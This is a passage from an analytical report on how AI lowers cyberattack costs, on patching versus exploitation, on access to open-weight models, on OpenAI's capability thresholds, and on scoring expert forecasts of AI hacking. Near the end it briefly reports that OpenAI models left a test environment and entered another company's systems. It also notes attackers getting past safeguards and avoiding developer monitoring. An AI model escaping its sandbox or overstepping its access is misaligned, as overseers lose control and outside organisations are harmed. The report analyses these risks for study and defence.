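| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Remote control | 6% | 3 |
| Installing a foothold | 3% | 2 |

A typical attack had two or three bottlenecks, so removing one would still leave the attacker with substantial costs. The averages come from a small number of cases, which the researchers chose for their exceptional impact. The attack on the software company SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of the final step from $16,500 to $525,000. The researchers based labour costs on a Google expert earning $500,000 a year. For criminals with lower wages, purchases such as servers would make up a larger share of the cost.

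In the early tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on evading detection, succeeding 40% of the time, compared with 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues relate evasion mainly to installation and remote control, which together made up about 10% of the cost of an attack in the survey. Even a model that did both steps for free would have saved these attackers little money, although avoiding detection has value that a cost estimate doesn't capture. More recent models are better at exploiting flaws than at evading detection, as GPT-6 Astra's weak evasion score in Irregular's exercises showed.

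Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, doubts that a single step holds back most cybercrime and expects agents to help with many steps at once. The survey partly supports him, since costs were spread more evenly across steps in the large data breaches than in the other attacks. If AI cuts the cost of every step to a tenth, the cost of the whole attack also falls to a tenth, regardless of which step cost the most.

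### How lower costs lead to more attacks

A profit-seeking criminal attacks when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

probability of success × gain > cost

In a hypothetical case where an attack costs $5,000 and has a 5% chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if success would yield more than $100,000. If the cost falls to $500 and the chance of success stays the same, the threshold falls to $10,000. The number of additional attacks depends on how many organisations lie between the two thresholds and whether the attackers can handle that many victims.

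Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a great many firms with poor security have been able to survive because skilled attackers were scarce and nobody bothered to attack them. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity" and gives the example of a 50-employee software company that is safe mainly because capable attackers have better targets. Irregular adds that AI could end this scarcity by speeding up the steps that require rare expertise, even if it doesn't run the whole attack.

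The argument is plausible for attacks that need little human attention once they begin, but weaker where something other than hacking skill limits attackers. In the estimates by Murray and colleagues, the number of attacks per attacker was never the main source of increased damage, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a shortage of infrastructure to keep that number down. Ransomware groups also have to negotiate with each victim and launder the payment.

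### The race between patching and exploitation

After someone discovers a flaw, the damage depends on whether the victim repairs it before an attacker exploits it. If both events are equally likely on any given day, however much time has already passed, then

probability of exploitation first = T_patch / (T_patch + T_exploit)

where T_patch and T_exploit are the average times each side needs. If patching takes 30 days on average and exploitation 90 (invented figures), attackers win 25% of the races. If AI cuts their time to nine days, they win 77%. If patching also becomes ten times faster, the figure returns to 25%.

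Defenders who keep pace may still suffer more attacks, because AI also increases the number of flaws people discover. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unrepaired flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it.

| Rates per unit of time | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploits, as published | Fewest exploits that would balance the queue |
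|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| Everything four times faster | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| Only discovery and attack four times faster | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The published exploit rates are lower than the model's own assumptions imply. In a steady state, flaws must leave the queue as fast as they arrive, so attackers exploit every flaw that defenders don't patch. The last column gives the minimum exploit rates this implies. With this correction, exploits still rise fourfold when both sides speed up equally, and by much more when only attackers speed up.

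The estimated size of the effect is less trustworthy. The model assumes that every flaw is eventually patched or exploited, but Murphy and Stone point out that there are more flaws than attackers have time to use. It also assumes that new flaws will keep arriving four times as fast forever, but the supply should eventually shrink if AI is mainly finding old flaws sooner.

Averages also don't show how slow the slowest defenders are. In data on more than 4,400 flaws in open-source projects, Yun and colleagues found that very long repair times were much more common than a simple random process would produce. Once a flaw is repaired, users still have to install the update. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some of the others may update automatically without a written policy, but many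 probably take longer.

Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, shows how such delays happen. On 6 March 2017, the makers of a program it used announced a serious flaw. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, and the company took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million people. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of systems, but Equifax had done neither. It could have prevented the breach without AI, and a better model wouldn't have helped a company that hadn't acted on its own audit. But attackers who can write an exploit within a day of an announcement leave such companies much less time to find systems they have overlooked.

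### Whether attackers gain a lasting advantage

A simple calculation shows why the advantage might shift over time. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they have found and defenders haven't:

usable flaws = 100 × x × (1 − x)

If attackers and defenders each find 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 9% of the total. If each side finds 50%, attackers can use 25%, and if each finds 90%, the figure falls back to 9%. Improving both sides' tools therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone attribute the general result to a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, but stress that it assumes defenders invest. A firm that doesn't install patches gets no benefit from the flaws developers have fixed. Changes to programs also introduce new flaws.

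*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but gave three reasons why this could change. First, the most capable AI is expensive to run, and defenders have to protect all their systems while attackers can concentrate on one. Second, automating every stage of an attack would let it proceed at machine speed. Third, attackers can tolerate unreliable AI, but defenders risk causing the damage they are trying to prevent, for example if an automatic repair shuts down a hospital's computers.

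The argument about expense is strongest for software that only one organisation uses, such as a bank's own payment system, because that organisation has to pay for the search for flaws itself. The developer of a browser or an operating system can pay for one search and protect everyone who installs the update, as Google has done with its large batches of repairs to Chrome.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examined nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would affect each. For example, attackers need only one success and choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design the networks, can watch what happens on them and outnumber the attackers. Lohn concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

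There is good evidence that AI gives attackers a temporary advantage over organisations that patch slowly, since models already turn published flaws into working exploits and these organisations aren't speeding up their patching as quickly as attackers are speeding up exploit development. The case for a permanent advantage over everyone is much weaker, because it requires developers to keep creating flaws faster than they can find and repair them with AI's help.

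### Who can use the model

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to whatever the model can do. They suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but leave this factor out because determined attackers can still bypass them. If A is the share of attackers with unrestricted access, a rough correction is

damage = damage without AI + A × (damage with full access − damage without AI)

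In an example with invented figures, if yearly damage would be $100 million with no attackers having access and $300 million with all of them having it, it would be $150 million with a quarter having it.

Saxe argues that monitoring kept A low even where safeguards failed. Developers log what their users do, so an attacker who tricked a model into helping still risked exposing their methods and targets to investigators. He thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk in June 2026, because it was the first open-weight model widely considered good enough for long tasks, and a criminal could run it privately on eight high-end processors. He expects an underground market to sell access to such models, much as criminals already sell stolen passwords.

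Monitoring didn't deter every attacker, since Anthropic has had to ban accounts, including those behind the 2025 espionage campaign. We can't tell from these bans how many others it deterred. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September fits Saxe's prediction, though stronger closed models also appeared in that period. One reader of his essay suggested that criminals hadn't already adopted DeepSeek's capable V4 models in large numbers because large models are still hard to run privately. If so, A will rise gradually after each open-weight release.

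Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones, so restricting a closed model mostly delays the damage. The delay still helps if defenders use it to repair flaws. Saxe concludes that developers should give defenders their best models quickly, even if some attackers also get access.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

AI companies normally base release decisions on a capability threshold rather than an estimate of damage. They set the threshold in advance and commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

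OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently. It uses one test for each skill. A model must pass all three to be considered for a High capability rating, but passing doesn't prove that it is High, because the tests lack the active defences and clutter of real networks. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was High but treated it as such as a precaution.

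A fixed threshold can make a small difference look like a large one. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough for a High rating. But on the consistency test, the score rose only from 87% to 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also considered other tests and the judgement of its safety advisers, so this result alone may not have decided the rating.

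Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new attack on a well-protected target from a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release, and that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

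Neither definition specifies a number of attackers, a success rate or an amount of damage. "Many" systems could mean ten or a thousand, and testers disagree about what counts as well protected. Murray and colleagues object that a company that doesn't measure the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. They are right, but their own estimates are too uncertain to show this either, since the upper limits are up to 200 times the lower ones. A threshold at least lets a company act before anyone can estimate the damage.

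To assess a release properly, OpenAI would need to compare the expected damage if GPT-6 Astra is available under safeguards, if it is withheld, and if attackers use the best alternative. It would then have to weigh the difference against the flaws that defenders could repair with the model and the legitimate work that the safeguards interrupt. The labels "High" and "Critical" cover only the model's capability, which is one input to that comparison.

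## Using expert forecasts and checking their record

Every estimate of future damage relies at some point on expert judgement, so the track record of that judgement matters. Experts have published forecasts about AI and hacking since at least 2018. Some can now be checked against events, but others are too vague to be proved wrong.

### How to write a forecast that can be scored

A forecast can be scored if it has a named measure, a date, a probability and a source that will be used to judge it. "AI will soon be able to hack companies" has no date, and almost any break-in would confirm it. A forecast that can be scored, with an invented probability, would be: "There is a 60% probability that by 31 December 2027, AISI will have reported that a model completed at least half of its attacks on a simulated network, out of ten or more attempts, while a human security team responded in real time."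 The forecaster should also decide in advance how to score the forecast if AISI never runs such a test, because otherwise it would be counted as wrong for a reason unrelated to AI.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

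| Probability given (invented) | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 20% | no | 0.04 |
| 60% | yes | 0.16 |

The four squared differences add up to 0.70, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.175. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Most of this forecaster's penalty comes from the one confident mistake.

Exaggerating doesn't improve the score. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

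(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only if p equals q, so honesty pays. The second part is luck, which no forecaster can remove.

A low score can also come from easy questions. Anyone who gives each of a hundred far-fetched disasters a 1% chance will probably score close to zero. Comparisons between forecasters should therefore use the same questions, and several of them, because one outcome shows little about anyone's skill.

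### Two early reports without dates or probabilities

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, predicted that AI would "alleviate the existing tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks". Attackers previously had to choose between sending one bulk email to thousands of people and writing a convincing one to each of a few. The report considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within the next five years, up to early 2023.

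The prediction got the direction right. In the trial with 7,700 university staff, personalised AI emails were cheap to produce and beat generic ones, but an expert's tailored emails did better still, so AI had eased the trade-off without removing it. That trial appeared in 2026 and the earlier 101-person trial in 2024, so the five-year limit may have been slightly too short. The report didn't specify how much easier attacks would become, so the prediction is too vague to score.

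*Automating Cyber Attacks* (2020), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered which uses of machine learning attackers were more or less likely to adopt. Ben Buchanan and his colleagues were cautious, and later re-tests of PassGAN and neural fuzzers suggest this was justified for the systems of the time. But the largest gains since then have come from general-purpose language models, not from specialised networks like those. This report is also too vague to score, because its judgements have no probabilities or deadlines.

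### The NCSC's assessments of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC's forecasts are easier to check because it uses fixed terms for probability, taken from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

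NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The scores below use the middle of each range.

| Forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | No count separates AI's effect from other causes | can't be scored |
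| 2024: "more advanced uses" of AI are "unlikely" before 2025 | No known case in a real attack | 0.09 |
| 2025: criminals are "highly likely" to use AI more by 2027 | They do | 0.02 |
| 2025: AI will "almost certainly" shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation | The time fell, but AI's part in this is unknown | can't be scored |
| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" | Models managed it in a simulation, but no attacker is known to have done so | 0.49 or 0.09 |

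The best score belongs to the least useful forecast, since hardly anyone doubted in 2025 that criminals would use AI more.

The forecast about full automation was the boldest, and whether it was right depends on what "development" means. According to the assessment, the "development" of fully automated attacks was unlikely, and skilled people would have to stay involved. If "development" means that the capability exists, it arrived sooner than forecast, given the Astra models' results on Zero Energy and the July break-in at Hugging Face. If it means that attackers carry out such attacks, the forecast has not yet been proven wrong. The forecast period, "to 2027", could finish at the start or the end of that year.

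The NCSC did warn in the same document that "technical surprise is likely". The warning is sensible, but it makes the forecast harder to score because any error can count as the surprise. The 2024 assessment has a similar problem, because it assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI without defining what would count as one.

The NCSC's forecast also contained a table of expected uplift for different attackers. It expected organised criminals and most state groups to gain most in studying targets, deceiving people and sorting stolen data, and only minimally in making malware and exploits and moving through networks. In Anthropic's survey of banned accounts, few attackers used AI to move through networks, as the table suggests, but most used it to develop tools. Frequent use isn't the same as uplift, so this is only weak evidence that the NCSC underestimated AI's help with malware.

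To test the 2024 forecast, the NCSC proposed treating more numerous, complex and damaging attacks as a sign that attackers had harnessed AI. This test is too weak, because attacks can increase for many other reasons.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives numerical estimates of the hacking ability of the best internal models at the leading American company and its leading Chinese rival.

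| Measure | Forecast for December 2025 | Forecast for December 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 80% | 100% | about 82% in November 2025, essentially saturated in April 2026 |
| Hacking horizon | 50 minutes | 5 hours | not measured in the same way |
| Chinese company's lag, implied by the two horizons | about 11 months | about 6 months | 6 to 10 months in 2025, 4 to 7 by mid-2026 (open-weight models) |

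Dean's Cybench forecast was close for 2025 and too low for 2026. It was much more accurate than the fitted Cybench trend published two months earlier. But he was forecasting the score with ten attempts at each task and with unreleased models included, which should be higher than the 82% scored by the public model. His 2025 forecast was therefore probably a little low too.

Dean's hacking horizon is the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, at no greater cost than a top team of five people. Task length is the time the team would take. AISI and Lyptus measure tasks by the hours one expert needs, so their results can't settle whether his forecast was right. Dean derived the five hours from a perfect Cybench score. The hardest Cybench task took the fastest team 25 hours, and he divided by five because he assumed a team facing a real target would have to try about five approaches.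 If "essentially saturated" performance on Cybench is close enough to 100%, models reached five hours by that conversion around April 2026, eight months earlier than he forecast.

The growth rate can be checked more directly. The forecast rise from 50 minutes to five hours in a year implies a doubling time of 4.6 months, and AISI later estimated 4.7 months. This agreement is impressive for a forecast made before most of the data existed, though the two series measure different tasks.

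The table's last row shows how much earlier the American company in Dean's forecast reached the same horizon as the Chinese company, assuming steady growth between his dates. Dean didn't score this row himself. AISI's estimates compare released models, and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese. Dean was right that the gap would narrow, and roughly right about its size.

He also forecast the risk of AI escaping human control, giving a 1% chance that by December 2026 a model could secretly take over some of its company's computers and a chance of under 1% that it could copy itself elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered another company's systems, which fitted neither description. Even careful forecasts can miss an event because the forecaster did not list it.

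### Polls and markets

Dean drew on two polls of participants at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would "most likely" steal an American company's frontier model before 2030. That 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, not their estimate of the probability of theft. All 21 may have thought theft only slightly more likely than not, or nearly certain, and the average probability would be very different in the two cases.

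In January 2025, ten people gave a 41.5% chance that OpenAI's Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet the highest of five security levels before 2028. The forecast's Brier score, or squared error, will be 0.17 if this doesn't happen and 0.34 if it does. But the highest level means withstanding a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and the question had no appointed judge to decide whether a data centre could do that. None of these polls has reached its deadline yet.

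A prediction market turns such opinions into a price. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. Markets need a clear rule for paying out, which is rarely possible for questions about AI in real attacks because investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Questions about published test results are easier to settle.

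### Do forecasts of capability run slow and forecasts of damage run fast?

The record on capability mostly supports the first half of this idea. Capability grew faster than the fitted Cybench trend and Dean's Cybench forecast for 2026 implied. It also grew faster than the NCSC's forecast about automated attacks implied, if that forecast is read as being about capability.

AISI's forecasts were also too low, even though it had better information than almost anyone. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards in 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

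Repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now, so a good forecaster's revisions go down about as often as up. If each direction were equally likely, five upward revisions in a row would have a 1 in 32 chance. AISI could correct for this by adding some growth beyond its fitted trend. But two developments, reasoning models and the jump in April 2026, explain most of the errors, so the errors aren't independent evidence and don't show that today's forecasts will also underestimate growth.

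These forecasts don't support the idea that forecasts of damage predict it too early, because none of them predicted an amount of damage. The closest was a June 2026 alert by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It warned that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as Martin reports. Experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation by early November, but the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has observed began in September, three months after the alert. Neither observation shows whether the alert was right, because it gave no way to measure "fundamentally transform".

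The forecasts on record often included numbers for capability but not for damage, although estimates of damage exist. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. A forecaster could predict what this research would find if somebody repeated it in 2028 with the same method.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

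The NCSC's annual review of November 2026 contains the most prominent current forecasts. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) gives a more detailed schedule for the next three years, and Dean's forecast runs to the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Main reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC: a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on Britain's critical infrastructure is "highly likely" by 2028 | AI speeds up choosing targets, finding weaknesses and writing malware, and old systems have known flaws | Investigators look for AI in such attacks and find none by the deadline |
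| NCSC: AI will scale up existing methods more than it finds new flaws | Most successful attacks still use known flaws, stolen credentials and deception | A growing share of attacks start with a previously unknown flaw |
| NCSC: defenders will keep a structural advantage | They own their systems, and can monitor and change them | Serious breaches rise even among organisations that patch quickly and use AI |
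| Koch: most criminals won't become elite hackers | They will buy packaged AI services instead of developing the skills | Many criminals without specialist help use flaws that they found themselves |
| Dean: the hacking horizon grows from 5 hours to 200,000 during 2027 | AI makes AI research up to 1,000 times faster | In August 2027, models still fail at most tasks that take an expert team a week |

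The ransomware forecast has a probability of 80 to 90%, but its deadline is unclear. Constantin writes "by 2028", while EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) has "before 2028". The headline of the agency's own announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), gives two years, which means November 2028. That headline also omits the probability and describes Britain as "facing" such attacks. The headline of ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) likewise presents the forecast as a certainty.

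The forecast could easily come true without AI having changed much. EconoTimes reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, about three quarters of them believed to have links to states. That leaves about 50. Suppose 25 of those were ransomware attacks and AI-powered malware played a part in 7% of such attacks (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one within a year would then be

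1 − 0.93²⁵ ≈ 84%

The NCSC's prediction would be correct even if 93% of attackers did not use AI. A prediction about the share of attacks that use AI, or about the damage those attacks do, would be more informative.

Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, also warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. That phrase isn't one of the agency's fixed probability terms, but the annual review gives a baseline for checking the warning. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. If the next review shows similar numbers, the warning was wrong or at least early.

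The NCSC's confidence in defenders seems to conflict with the view of its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon. He argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks will probably grow (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Both can be right if Chismon is describing the next year or two and the review a longer period. The review adds that defenders will have the advantage only if they invest. Unless the NCSC names a date by which defenders should have the advantage, it can blame any number of breaches on a failure to invest.

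Koch doubts that AI will give everyone elite skills. He expects it to make each step of an attack cheaper and to reach most criminals as a service. He forecast that criminal services would start to package whole agent-run attacks in 18 to 36 months, so not before late 2027. Something close to this had already arrived by November 2026, when the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones. It also found that these tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Koch therefore seems right about the kind of change, but his timing seems at least a year too late. He gave no probabilities, so his forecasts cannot be given a Brier score.

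The forecast that AI will mostly scale up existing methods looks less likely to hold than it did. ABC News reported that in the last week of October, companies and governments rushed to fix two critical flaws, found with AI's help, in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. The forecast is about attackers, so researchers' discoveries don't count against it, but they show that the capability exists. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". When a model will first solve an Elite challenge would be a good question for forecasters, because one company's published result would settle it.

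Dean's forecast for 2027 is the most extreme and the easiest to refute. Growth from five hours to 200,000 in a year means that the horizon doubles every 24 days on average. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, it would reach only about 29 hours. The two paths separate early:

| Date | Dean's forecast | Five hours, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 9 hours |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 16 hours |
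| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 29 hours |

Nobody has a test with tasks that take a team 400 hours, but shorter tasks could still refute the forecast. If the best models of August 2027 fail at most tasks that take a strong team 40 hours, their horizon is well short of 400 hours. Success on those tasks would rule out the slower path but wouldn't confirm the forecast. Dean tentatively predicts that attack and defence will approach a balance in 2028 that favours defenders, so even he doesn't expect attackers to gain a lasting advantage.
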